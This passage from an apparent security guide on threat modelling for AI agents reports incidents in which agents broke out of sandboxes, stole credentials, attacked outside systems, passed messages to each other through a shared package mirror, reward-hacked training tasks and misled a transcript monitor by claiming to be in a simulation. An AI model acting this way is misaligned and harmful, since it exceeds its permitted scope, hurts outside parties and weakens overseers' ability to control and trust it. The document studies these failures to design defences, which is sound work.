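Even so, a reduction of this size would mean that propensity depends on the whole agent, including its harness and prompt. An assumption that held when tested on the product may then fail for the same model in a research sandbox. An engineer who shortens a system prompt to get a cleaner measurement has changed the threat model, and the security team needs to know.

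### Anthropic's training environments

A training environment consists of a task, the tools for doing it and the code that scores the attempt. Anthropic has reviewed its environments for reward hacking since it trained Claude Sonnet 3.7, but by spring 2026 its engineers were producing environments faster than reviewers could check them. By then it had also found that it had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning in some runs, which can teach a model to hide what it is thinking.

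In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the software and the review process, and asked the people who had written the environments to test and repair them. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs. The problems included broken tasks and misconfigurations as well as reward hacking, so the figure does not measure how common cheating was.

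The freeze did not catch everything. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags from its automated monitors as false positives, which kept flawed environments in training for longer. Security teams have long dealt with wrongly dismissed alerts and could help a machine-learning team decide when a reviewer may close a flag and who should check that decision.

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2026) studied what happens without such reviews. They trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of Anthropic's real environments where models had cheated during earlier training or reviewers had found that cheating was possible. They then put the model through simulated hacking tests in which another AI model made up the results of every command.

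The trained model broke out of its simulated sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside companies to get an answer key. In one simulation, its instructions excluded targets outside the exercise, but it attacked an outside system even after describing that system as real. Before this training, the same model never made an unauthorised attack. In a later, simpler re-creation of the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic found that the trained model attacked in 38% of runs, while eight production models never did.

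This is good evidence that rewarded cheating can lead to intrusion, but weaker evidence about any real incident, because the researchers deliberately selected flawed environments, whereas a normal training run mixes them with sound ones. Anthropic compared the model with its earlier self and with released models, but does not describe a control model given the same amount of training on sound tasks, so the extra training itself may explain part of the change. Qi and colleagues conclude only tentatively that reward hacking is a plausible risk factor behind the recent incidents.

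Golechha, Black and Bloom, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, studied a related question outside a company's production training. Their paper's title, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, indicates that they found some of the wider misbehaviour that an Anthropic study reported in 2025.

The deliberately trained model behaved well in tests without a clear scorer, which is the most awkward finding for a threat model. The researchers found no sign that it pursued self-preservation or research sabotage. It pursued a high score, and ordinary behaviour tests barely revealed that. A security team that hears the model passed such tests has learned little about how it will act when a scorer is present and the task is impossible.

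### The dispute over cause

Some security experts regard the Hugging Face breach as an ordinary failure of containment. Rich Mogull, chief analyst of the Cloud Security Alliance, saw "a sandbox with a hole" and a system that nobody seemed to be monitoring, according to TechTarget's *What CISOs should take from the Hugging Face-OpenAI incident*. Jen Waltz, a security consultant, argued that the sandbox had worked but the environment around it had failed. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, compared guardrails to etiquette and access control to law.

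Their view has a lot in its favour, because security engineers can test whether a network path is closed far more reliably than anyone can test what a model will try to do, and a closed path blocks an agent whatever its reasons. But their view takes the agents' behaviour as given. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers warn better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

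OpenAI treats its incident as a failure of both security and alignment, the effort to make a model behave as its developers intend, and draws separate lessons for each. The evidence that alignment failed comes mostly from OpenAI itself, because the investigation by Wijk and colleagues did not cover root causes. METR has since urged companies to log such incidents and investigate what motivated the agents and how training or deployment produced those motives, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

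Anthropic changed its mind about these incidents. In July, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described them as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Claude had been told that it had no internet access and had been given the task of attacking something, so it believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were part of a simulation. It also pursued no goal of its own. Anthropic was encouraged that its newest model had stopped when it realised its target was real.

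By 31 August, Anthropic was naming both operational security and alignment as causes. In September it published a fuller assessment and withdrew the July diagnosis. It admitted it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. It now attributed the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify carrying on.

The case against Mythos 5 is the strongest. The model published a harmful package in a public software registry while writing that everything around it was simulated. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the run on its own to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly acknowledged such signs in about 1% of its actions.

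Anthropic also edited the evidence the model saw and restarted it from points within the run. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, stronger signs that the target was real raised the share of replies saying it might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model still acted outside its sandbox about 45% of the time. Only a blunt statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route.

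The encouraging case from July also became weaker. Anthropic replayed it from the point where its internal research model had identified its target as a real company and stopped, and the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. Opus 4.7 identified its target as real but treated its access as permitted. A notice denying access reduced the share of replays in which it contacted the target from about 69% to 23%, and a firm note from the operator reduced it to zero.

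These tests involved a handful of incidents, and Anthropic used AI models to grade most of the answers. The company says it generally trusts a model's written reasoning and its answers to questions more than results from edited replays, although such reasoning misled it in July. The revised diagnosis still seems better supported than the first, because several methods support it and the company had little to gain from a finding that made its model look worse.

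Anthropic then built simulated versions of the incidents. In a hacking exercise whose only solution was out of scope, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. An automated tester actively tried to provoke bad behaviour, so rates in ordinary use are probably lower. The newer models acted harmfully only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which was true, so it is hard to know how often they would act this way on a real network.

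### Who has to act under each diagnosis

If the failure was containment, the infrastructure and security teams have to close the path, and the machine-learning team can carry on as before. Anthropic's incidents fit this diagnosis fairly well in one respect, because the company believes they wouldn't have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. OpenAI's experience fits less well, because its teams closed a path in early July and the agents found another within days.

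If the teams diagnose an alignment problem, the machine-learning team has to fix the tasks and the training. Anthropic's comparison of models suggests that this can help a great deal, but a fall from 82% to about 30% still leaves too much for a security team to ignore. Retraining also takes time, and it can't protect runs that start before it is finished.

The decision to release Mythos 5 shows why other teams need a say. Anthropic had trained two versions, one of which included tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason and rewarded the model for accepting failure. Anthropic suspected that these tasks made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them much more usable. That version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation, so Anthropic released it. The company now calls removing the tasks a mistake that probably contributed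 to the model's unusual misalignment. Its account of the choice covers usability and alignment scores, but not whether the sandboxes could contain a model that was more inclined to keep trying.

If teams diagnose a failure as operational, the fix is to change the prompt or the harness. That can be the quickest fix, but it may not last through a long run. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 of its scope immediately before an action, the model stopped 90% of the time. When three turns separated the reminder from the action, it stopped 40% of the time. So if a machine-learning engineer writes a clear scope into the opening prompt, the security team can't assume it will still work as a control hours later.

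The diagnoses conflict mainly when an organisation wants a single cause. In OpenAI's case, the agents needed both a reason to leave and a way out. The causes can also reinforce each other. An Anthropic monitor that reviews transcripts after a run flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's claims that it was in a simulation. The monitor flagged about 50% when the written reasoning was removed. The model's misalignment had weakened a security control, which a team working only on misalignment or only on security could easily have missed.

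### Writing an assumption down

A usable assumption states what the agent can do, how often it tries, what evidence supports this, when that evidence was gathered and what would make the teams reconsider. The example below is for an imaginary organisation that plans to run Claude Opus 5 on coding tasks in sandboxes that share a package mirror.

| Part | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Capability | The agent may be able to find an unknown flaw in the mirror and reach the internet through it. |
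| Propensity | It tries to leave its sandbox in about 15% of simulated tasks that it can't finish inside. The rate for our own tasks is unknown. |
| Evidence | OpenAI's agents exploited such flaws in July 2026, though they used different models. The 15% comes from Anthropic's simulations, in which an automated tester tried to provoke misbehaviour. |
| Date | September 2026 |
| Revise when | We change the model, harness, system prompt or reasoning allowance; a task proves unsolvable; an expected tool breaks; or anyone sees an agent probe the mirror or write to it. |

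The machine-learning team would normally fill in the entry for propensity and the security team the entry for capability, but each should be able to question the other's entry. The infrastructure team would often be the first to see the events in the last row.

Teams should give capability more weight than propensity. They can use a low propensity to decide which runs to watch less closely, but it is a poor reason to leave a path open. Anthropic's pre-release tests did not reveal how severe Mythos 5's behaviour was, and results vary widely between scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took severely harmful actions in 27% of the simulated hacking exercises but tried to leave its sandbox in 70% of the coding scenarios, so either result alone would have been misleading.

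The revision event is the part most likely to make teams reconsider an assumption. Suppose OpenAI had recorded in April that agents would use Artifactory only to install packages, and had agreed to revise this entry if anyone saw an agent use Artifactory for something else. The team that noticed the messages in late May could then have simply reported that the assumption was false, without having to decide whether the messages amounted to a security incident.

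## Mapping the system and its threats in a joint session

An assumption such as "the agent may find a flaw in the mirror" is useful only if the teams know what the mirror can reach. To find out, they need a diagram of the whole system, and often nobody in the organisation can draw one alone.

An imaginary company sells booking software and uses a coding agent to fix bugs. The agent gets a bug report, works in a sandbox and installs packages from an internal mirror. It pushes its fix to the code repository as a branch, a separate copy of the code. An engineer reviews the branch. If the engineer approves it, the company releases the new code using a deployment credential, a secret key that lets whoever holds it change the live system.

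A session on this system can follow Shostack's four questions, using newer advice from Microsoft to answer them for AI. Researchers do not appear to have tested such a session with machine-learning, infrastructure and security teams all present.

### Who attends and what they bring

Five people are enough for the session. The machine-learning team sends the engineer who maintains the harness. The infrastructure team sends whoever runs the mirror and the build server, which tests new code. The security team sends one person who manages credentials and another who reads alerts. The fifth runs the meeting and keeps the record, and should have no stake in the design.

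Microsoft advises modelling the system as it actually operates rather than the simplified version in the design documents. Each team should therefore bring current records. The machine-learning team brings the agent's prompt and the list of tools in the harness, the infrastructure team brings the live network rules, and the security team brings a list of credentials showing where each one is and what it gives access to.

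The group starts by agreeing what the agent must never do. Microsoft wants such limits settled early because some risks are unacceptable whatever the benefit. The booking company's teams decide that the agent must never reach the internet and that no code may go live without an engineer's approval. They also list the components they expect the agent to reach, called the permitted set: the sandbox, the mirror and the repository.

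Each team draws its own part of the system before the meeting, so that everyone can see what each team would have left out. Drawing a good diagram takes some skill. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024), the published plan for an experiment, gives participants a finished diagram because earlier work found that drawing one was challenging. *TRACE* (2026), which surveys threat-modelling methods before proposing its own, lists STRIDE's dependence on the quality of the diagram among its well-documented weaknesses.

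### Three diagrams and two hidden paths

The booking company's teams arrive with these diagrams. An arrow means that one component can send requests to another.

```
MACHINE-LEARNING TEAM
  harness --> sandbox --> mirror
              sandbox --> repository

INFRASTRUCTURE TEAM
  package server --> internet
  repository --> build server --> package server

SECURITY TEAM
  sandbox --X--> internet     (the firewall blocks this)
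  build server --[deployment credential]--> live system
```

The machine-learning team's diagram ends at the repository, because the agent's task ends when it pushes its fix. The infrastructure team knows that the package server contacts the internet when someone requests a package it doesn't have, and that pushing any branch makes the build server run that branch's tests. The security team has blocked the sandbox from the internet and set the build server to release code only after an engineer approves it.

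Each diagram is accurate, and none shows a broken rule. To join them, the group has to notice that the "mirror" and the "package server" are the same machine. Then two paths appear:

```
sandbox --> mirror --> internet
sandbox --> repository --> build server --[deployment credential]--> live system
```

The path to the live system depends on three facts, and each team knew only one of them. The agent can write tests as well as fixes, the build server runs those tests before anyone reviews them, and the deployment credential is on the machine that runs them. The approval rule controls when the build server uses the credential, but does not stop other code on that machine from reading it.

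### Calculating what the sandbox can reach

With six components, people can find the paths by eye. Real diagrams are often much larger, so it helps to have a method that a short program can carry out.

Treat each component as a node. Draw a directed edge from *u* to *v* if whoever controls *u* can cause a request to *v*. Then build up the set of reachable nodes in rounds:

- *R*₀ = {sandbox}
- *R*ₙ₊₁ = *R*ₙ together with every node *v* that has an edge *u* → *v* from some *u* in *R*ₙ

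The calculation stops when a round adds no nodes. It always ends, because every earlier round adds at least one. The result, Reach(sandbox), is everything the agent could get to by any chain of requests. If *P* is the permitted set, the findings are the members of Reach(sandbox) that are not in *P*.

The company's firewall rule removes one edge, sandbox → internet. But the company wanted a security invariant (a property that must always hold), namely that the internet is not in Reach(sandbox). The first round still adds the mirror to the set through sandbox → mirror, and the second adds the internet through mirror → internet. The invariant holds only if the teams cut at least one edge on every path from the sandbox to the internet.

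The calculation needs a small extension to handle credentials, because reading one can open new paths to the agent. The teams label each edge that needs a credential and keep a second set, *K*, of the credentials the agent could have read. When the agent can reach a component, they add every credential readable there to *K*. A labelled edge counts only once its credential is in *K*. The calculation stops when neither set grows.

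| Round | What it adds | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sandbox | The agent starts here |
| 1 | Mirror, repository | The agent needs both for its work |
| 2 | Internet, build server | The mirror fetches packages; a push starts a build |
| 3 | Deployment credential | Code running on the build server can read it |
| 4 | Live system | The credential opens it |

The calculation produces three findings: the internet, the build server and the live system. A finding isn't always a fault. For example, the agent's fixes need testing on the build server, so the teams add that server to the permitted set.

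To cut the path to the internet, they remove the mirror's outside connection. A separate import job now copies approved packages into the mirror. The arrow runs from the job to the mirror, so the agent can't follow it outwards. However, if the job chose what to fetch from the mirror's list of failed requests, agents could influence it, which would reopen the path.

To protect the live system, the teams move the deployment credential to a new release server, which runs only approved code. They then recalculate what the agent can reach, and the result is the sandbox, mirror, repository and build server, which matches the permitted set. This result leaves out the edge from the repository to the release server, because an engineer has to approve the change first. If the teams include that edge, the agent can reach the live system again, so the engineer's review is now the only control that prevents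 this.

The method overstates some dangers. The old mirror may have been able to request only one named package from one public registry, which is far less than open internet access. It is still reasonable to count the edge, because OpenAI's agents twice used a package server to reach the internet.

It can also understate danger, because nobody has drawn an edge for a flaw they don't know about. The teams can allow for this by assuming the agent has taken over the mirror. They add an edge for every connection the mirror's machine could make, including those it never normally uses, and run the calculation again.

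The method misses OpenAI's message board. Two sandboxes can both send requests to the mirror, but the mirror sends requests to neither, so neither sandbox is in the other's reachable set. The teams need a separate check that lists every component that two sandboxes can each write to and read from.

### Listing and ranking the threats

Reachability shows where an agent could go. To find what could go wrong in the places it is allowed to use, the group applies STRIDE to the joined diagram, one element at a time. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a review of methods, doesn't count free brainstorming as STRIDE.

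The number of questions grows quickly. The diagram in one recent case study, discussed below, had 46 elements, so asking about all six categories for each would mean 276 questions. *TRACE* calls this "threat explosion". The booking company's teams can limit it by starting with the components on the two hidden paths and anything that several sandboxes share. Microsoft also recommends looking for accidents that can happen without an attacker, such as people relying too much on a system's output.

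STRIDE has no built-in way to rank threats. *TRACE* reports that DREAD, STRIDE's companion scoring system, fell out of favour because its scores were subjective. Microsoft suggests using impact to set a threat's priority and likelihood to shape the response. It warns that multiplying the two makes severe but rare events look safe. If the booking company runs 2,000 agent tasks a day, a serious failure would happen about every five days even if only one task in 10,000 went badly wrong.

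The teams therefore rank an unreviewed release highest, even though they don't expect it to happen often. They expect agents to tamper with tests more often, but the damage would be smaller, so an automatic check is enough.

Having all three teams present also helps with ranking the threats. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), a user study, found that participants saw information disclosure and data tampering as the most critical STRIDE threats to machine-learning models, followed by spoofing and repudiation. That ranking makes sense for a model that stores data and makes predictions, but elevation of privilege is probably the worst threat for the booking company's agent, and a group thinking mainly about models could easily rank it too low.

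### The record

The session should produce the joined diagram, the permitted set and a short table. The booking company holds its session on 1 December 2026 and ends with six rows in its table.

| Threat | Assumption | Control | Owner | Test | Review date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent releases code that nobody has reviewed | The build server runs whatever tests are in a branch | The deployment credential is on a separate release server | Security | Run a branch build that lists the credentials it can see; the deployment credential must be absent | 15 January 2027 |
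| The agent reaches the internet through the mirror | The agent may find an unknown flaw in the mirror | The mirror has no outside connection; a separate job imports packages | Infrastructure | Ask for a missing package from a sandbox; the mirror must send nothing out | 15 January 2027 |
| Agents leave each other messages on the mirror | Permission to install packages may be enough to leave a message | Each run has its own read-only credential and its own view of the mirror | Infrastructure | Try to leave a mark from one sandbox and find it from another | 1 February 2027 |
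| Text in a package or bug report misleads the agent | The agent can't reliably tell data from instructions | Approved packages only; the agent can change only one project | Machine learning | Plant a harmless instruction and check that nothing changes outside the project | 1 February 2027 |
| An engineer approves a harmful change without reading it properly | Reviewers hurry when the queue is long | Ten reviews an hour per person; a second check on 15% | Nobody yet | Put a known bad change in the queue | 15 December 2026 |
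| The agent edits the tests so that a broken fix passes | The agent tries to pass the tests by any route | The build server also runs the original tests | Machine learning | Submit a broken fix with altered tests; the build must fail | 1 March 2027 |

The limits on reviewers are only a starting point. MAESTRO's *Worked Example*, a published threat model of an imaginary software-deployment system, gives them without evidence. Reviews should take place no later than their review dates, and sooner if any of the revision events that the teams listed with their assumptions occurs.

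The row with no owner gets the earliest date. All three teams depend on the engineers who review code, but those engineers weren't at the session. The teams could have hidden the missing owner by writing "shared" in the owner column.

### What the published frameworks find and miss

Teams can supplement their own ideas with the lists of threats to AI agents that security organisations publish. The three best-known lists differ in purpose and in how they cover the booking company's agent.

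The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published MAESTRO in February 2025. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, divides an agent system into seven layers. With the booking company's components added, they are:

1. Foundation models: the AI model
2. Data operations: the code and bug reports the agent reads
3. Agent frameworks: the harness
4. Deployment and infrastructure: the sandbox, mirror and build server
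5. Evaluation and observability: the tests and logs
6. Security and compliance, which cuts across the other layers: the credential and the approval rule
7. Agent ecosystem: the users and outside services

Teams list the threats in each layer, then look for threats that cross layers, and finally assess the risks and plan what to do. The cross-layer step matters most here because the layers resemble the division between teams. An organisation that only examined the layers one at a time would end up with something like the three separate diagrams.

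The *Worked Example* describes a threat that the cross-layer step can find. One AI agent reviews code and another releases it. A malicious change misleads the reviewing agent into sending a false approval, and the releasing agent then puts the change live with its own legitimate credentials. Security engineers call this a confused deputy: a trusted component that someone else steers into misusing its authority. The booking company's build server could become one too. However, the threats in the *Worked Example* all begin with attackers, mistakes by a model or tired reviewers, and none with an agent that looks for a way round an obstacle.

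OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software risks, released its *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) in December 2025. The entries are agent goal hijack, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of human trust, and rogue agents. The list associates rogue agents with misalignment, concealment and self-directed action. This entry is the closest match in any of these frameworks for an agent that exceeds its scope without an attacker. OWASP's older list for language-model applications has a related entry called excessive agency.

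MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, keeps a catalogue of attacks on AI systems called *ATLAS* (2026). Version 2026.07 has sixteen tactics, or attacker's goals, and the description of each begins "The adversary is", so a team that reads the catalogue literally will look for an outsider. The entry for lateral movement, which MITRE added in October 2025, lists agents as valuable targets because they often have more permissions than ordinary users. If the booking company counts the agent itself as a possible adversary, the tactics fit the company's hidden path well, because the agent explores its surroundings, obtains a credential and moves to another system.

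The table matches the frameworks to the six threats. The matches are matters of judgement.

| Threat | STRIDE | MAESTRO | OWASP's agentic list | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreviewed release | Elevation of privilege | Privilege escalation across layers | Identity and privilege abuse | Credential access |
| Internet through the mirror | Finds a flaw in the mirror, but not the path | Lateral movement across layers | Tool misuse, loosely | Lateral movement |
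| Messages on the mirror | Misses it if agents may write there | Mentions collusion, but not in its layer lists | Covers forged messages, not unplanned channels | Command and control, loosely |
| Misleading text | Tampering, loosely | Supply chain attacks; goal manipulation | Goal hijack; supply chain | Initial access |
| Hurried reviewer | Misses it | Approval fatigue, in the *Worked Example* | Exploitation of human trust | No tactic of its own |
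| Altered tests | Tampering | Manipulation of evaluation metrics, by an adversary | Rogue agents, loosely | Impact, loosely |

STRIDE does better on this example than its critics might expect, but *TRACE* notes that STRIDE's categories don't show whether an action was authorised. The booking company's agent has permission to push a branch, so no category identifies that push as the first step towards the live system. The message board is the hardest threat for all four, because agents use a permitted service in a way its designers never considered.

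Using every framework in one session would be slow, and their numbering could confuse people. "T3" means leaked secrets in the *Worked Example* but privilege compromise in the threat list it refers to. A reasonable compromise is to use STRIDE on the diagram and then check OWASP's ten names for anything missing. The reachability calculation covers much of MAESTRO's cross-layer step.

The security team can use ATLAS afterwards to decide what to monitor. MITRE grades the techniques in ATLAS by maturity, with labels such as "feasible", "demonstrated" and "realized", which helps to separate theoretical attacks from those that have happened. Zenity, which sells security for agents, worked with MITRE on the first 14 techniques and sub-techniques aimed specifically at agents. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026), part of MITRE, used ATLAS to study OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and worked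 out which techniques attackers depend on. Blocking those techniques should disrupt many attacks.

The mirror and the build server are ordinary computers, so the teams need ATT&CK, MITRE's larger catalogue, as well as ATLAS. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) reports that version 20 of ATT&CK, released in October, added techniques that target or use AI.

### Evidence that threat modelling works

The best-known field study took place at New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's computers. Stevens, Votipka and colleagues taught threat modelling to 25 of its staff, 37% of the workforce, and reported the results in *The Battle for New York* (2018). None of the 25 had used such a method in practice before.

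Participants used Center of Gravity, a method from military planning, rather than STRIDE. A person starts with an objective and identifies the asset that everything else depends on. They then ask what would stop that asset from working and who or what could cause this, including accidents, and write a plan to prevent it. After a one-hour class, participants applied the method to their own jobs in individual sessions, which took 37 minutes on average.

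The participants proposed 147 measures. By their own assessment, 33% were new, 31% improved existing defences and 36% were already in place. Two senior leaders judged 24 of the 25 plans likely to address the threats, but found nine too vague to carry out immediately. After 30 days, 20 participants said they used ideas from threat modelling in their daily work.

Stevens and colleagues then followed three of the resulting measures for 120 days. The agency had installed monitoring software on 1,331 machines it could not previously watch, and the software detected 541 intrusion attempts. A second login check on 80 accounts stopped attackers from taking over five privileged ones. In a 24-hour trial, outside researchers invited to look for flaws found three in a public web server.

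These figures measure the controls, and the same software would have detected the same intrusions if the agency had installed it for another reason. The more interesting finding is that the agency hadn't installed it before the threat modelling, even though it followed the relevant security standards. Threat modelling seems to have led people to notice gaps that compliance had left open. But the study had no comparison group, the participants were volunteers, and the people who ran the agency judged the plans. Some of the measures were standard advice that an ordinary security review might also have produced.

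The study supports a joint session only indirectly, because participants worked alone and all belonged to one security organisation. Even so, their jobs affected what they chose to protect. Of 18 technicians, 16 named a security tool as the central asset, while four of six people in supporting roles named something like relationships, funding or policy. Separate machine-learning, infrastructure and security teams probably differ even more.

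In a newer study, *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied three threat-modeling methods designed for AI to one company's system for reading customers' emails and writing market reports. This is the system with the 46-element diagram mentioned earlier. The researchers compared the results with OWASP's ten risks for language-model applications, nine of which were relevant.

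Together, the three methods covered four of the nine categories: prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, poisoned data or models, and excessive use of resources. None of them found supply chain vulnerabilities or excessive agency. This is worrying for the booking company, because its mirror is a supply chain problem and its deployment credential is arguably an excessive agency problem. The study covers a single system and measured coverage of a list, not whether the company became safer. The researchers left a category blank when a match was unclear, so the methods may do slightly better than this suggests.

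Neither study compared joint sessions with separate ones, so the case for bringing the teams together rests mainly on reasoning about the diagrams and on incidents such as OpenAI's.

### Stale documents and paperwork

A common objection is that a threat model is out of date as soon as someone changes the system. Agents make this worse, because a new tool or a small change to a prompt can alter what they can do. Leath and Huang (2026), in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, call this drift "the real enemy". One of the New York participants similarly complained about audits that "compliance is only as good as your last assessment".

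Leath and Huang offer a free tool called TITO, which scans code each time a developer proposes a change. It reports only the threats that the change adds and can block the change if they are serious. In their demonstration, it found 24 assets, 169 data flows and nine threats in about three seconds. They write that teams using it think about security earlier, but they built the tool and give no figures to support this.

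TITO currently works best on MAESTRO's first three layers because it reads code. The mirror's outside connection belongs to the fourth layer, so the tool might well miss the booking company's path to the internet. The company could instead repeat the reachability calculation every night from its live network rules and credential permissions, and alert the teams only when the result changes. This would catch a reopened connection by the next morning, but it wouldn't catch a change in the agent's behaviour, so the teams would still need to revise their assumptions.

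The other objection, that threat models turn into paperwork, is harder to answer with software. TITO produced 204 recommendations for one moderately complex agent, and few teams would read them all. MAESTRO's *Worked Example* lists 32 controls, only five of them fully in place. It rates hurried approvals as a high risk with no working control, yet describes that risk as "Accepted — highest priority". The system in the example is imaginary, but a real company could just as easily complete every section of a threat model and protect very little.

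Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) reports that, in the consultancy's experience, teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook risks or reduce them to "a checkbox exercise". A common language helps, but developers seem to want something more practical. In the study by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, seven developers read a report on the three methods. Those who said what would make them adopt one asked for templates, short training, clear ownership and a link to the ticket system they already used.

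New York's staff found a similar solution themselves. Within a week, six of them had set up a board of urgent priorities on a meeting-room wall, which they worked through in two-week periods. The agency's leaders later moved the board into project-management software. The booking company can likewise make each row of its table a ticket with the test attached. If nobody has run the test by the review date, the teams should treat the control as missing.

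## Who owns which risk, and which risks have no owner

An owner is the named person or team answerable for a risk or a control. When the booking company's session ended, nobody owned the risk that an engineer might approve a harmful change without reading it properly. The gap was easy to spot because one cell of the table read "Nobody yet". Most of the gaps in the 2026 reports were discovered only after an incident.

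### Boundaries and overlaps

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, treats safety as a problem of control. Her paper *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) and book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) describe a system in terms of its controllers, which can be people, departments or machines. Each controller gives instructions to a process, gets information back, and acts on its own picture of what the process is doing. An accident can happen without any part breaking, because two controllers may have different pictures or neither may be controlling the thing that goes wrong. Leveson draws on the French psychologist Jacques Leplat to argue that accidents are most likely where two controllers' duties meet or overlap.

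Leplat gives the example of a steelworks that had frequent accidents at the boundary between its blast furnace and transport departments. One signal, which showed transport workers the state of the furnace, stayed broken because each department was waiting for the other to repair it.

In an overlap, two controllers influence the same thing. Leveson's example is an Airbus A320 that crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990. The recommended approach mode, in which the aircraft controlled its own speed, required both pilots to switch off a guidance aid called the flight director. The pilot switched off his and assumed the copilot would do the same. The copilot didn't, and the aircraft entered a different descent mode, which contributed to the crash.

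These two cases need different fixes. Someone had to own the signal, and naming either department would probably have been enough. In the cockpit, both pilots already had a duty, so they needed a way to confirm that each had done his part. Adding a third person to check could make the problem of overlapping duties worse, because everyone would have one more colleague to rely on.

Leveson also reports that another French researcher, Faverge, suggested that coordination gets harder as more levels of management separate two departments from their first common manager. If a machine-learning team and an infrastructure team share no manager below the chief executive, a dispute over who maintains a package mirror may have to pass through many levels of management before it reaches someone in charge of both teams.

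The theory is based on accident investigations, which are a biased sample. Investigators look for confusion between departments and usually find some, but nobody counts the departmental boundaries that caused no trouble. The theory is therefore useful for deciding where to look for unowned risks, but it is a poor guide to how common they are.

### Seven recurring gaps

The 2026 reports contain a good deal about what failed but very little about what staff believed at the time, so the assumptions in the table are inferences. The last column lists what the companies have documented.

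| Gap | Who may assume that another team has it | What the 2026 reports document |
|---|---|---|
| Shared services | Machine learning and security leave the mirror to infrastructure, which relies on security's network rules | Agents used OpenAI's package server to communicate and to reach the internet |
| Shared credentials | Infrastructure issues one key for convenience and assumes that security can trace its use | Many OpenAI workloads used the same key by design |
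| Evaluation environments | Machine learning assumes that security has approved the sandbox; security assumes that whoever runs the test has checked it | Anthropic admits that its security programme missed evaluations |
| Models never meant for release | Researchers rely on the sandbox; security waits for the release review | A research-only model led the attack on Hugging Face |
| Quality of training tasks | Task writers rely on reviewers, who rely on the writers' knowledge of the task | Anthropic's reviewers dismissed correct warnings |
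| Statements in prompts about the network | Machine learning assumes that infrastructure has built what the prompt describes | Anthropic's prompts wrongly ruled out internet access |
| Ambiguous alerts | Security sees a research matter and researchers see a security matter | OpenAI traced an alert to a test and let the test continue |

OpenAI's package mirror was both a security control and a convenience, so each team could assume that another was looking after the part that mattered. OpenAI writes that accidental gaps often come from changes to a system that doesn't at first seem relevant to security, and a package server fits that description. After the breach, the company removed the server from its container service. Anthropic had also been retiring shared internal services as part of a security programme that began in April. Once a service is removed, nobody has to own it, but every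 team loses whatever it made easier.

The shared credential was a deliberate choice, too. A key that only fetches packages may have seemed too minor to need an owner. *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* (Goli, 2026), an opinion article by an AI engineer at the bank Capital One, argues that every agent should have its own identity, a named owner, a record of who approved it and a list of its credentials. Shared keys may last so long because the infrastructure team does the extra work of issuing separate ones, while the security team gets most of the benefit, a clear trail to each agent.

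Evaluation environments are the best-documented gap, because Anthropic has described its own omission. The company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but mostly it only had software review a sample of transcripts afterwards. A later check of its internal evaluations found several misconfigured sandboxes that models had made use of, though none of these cases compromised outside systems.

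Anthropic also writes that its internal security was "not a contributing factor" in the incidents it disclosed in July, since they happened in another company's environment. That is true of its internal network, but the incidents involved Anthropic's models in an environment it didn't own, which is the kind of boundary Leplat described.

Reviews tied to release can miss models that nobody plans to release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company handles severe risks under European and Californian law, covers models deployed externally, but covers internal ones only "in some cases", for risks from getting round oversight. OpenAI hasn't linked this limit to the July breach, so the connection is an inference. The research model that led the attack had only a few internal users. Its developers had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and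 a security team would want to know about both traits.

Monitoring also left these models out, although OpenAI's accounts differ on the extent. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, says its monitoring before the incident focused mainly on internal deployments and frontier training runs. The technical report, published eight days later, says the focus was on internal coding "rather than research workloads". Neither account includes evaluations in the main focus.

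On 19 July a second research-only model became involved. Its agents found secrets that earlier agents had left on the package server and used them to regain administrator rights. Containing the second model therefore required cleaning up after the earlier model's run, a duty that a team could easily miss if it thinks about its work one run at a time.

At Anthropic, environment owners write the training tasks, and separate teams handle quality and monitoring. Their responsibilities overlap, and the company is now tightening the rules on when a reviewer may dismiss a warning. Ownership is also hard because the worst effects of a flawed task may appear in someone else's results, where the task's owner may never see them. In February, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview, a model then in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had never mentioned one. It had learned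 the habit from other tasks that did. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the tasks that mentioned a reviewer.

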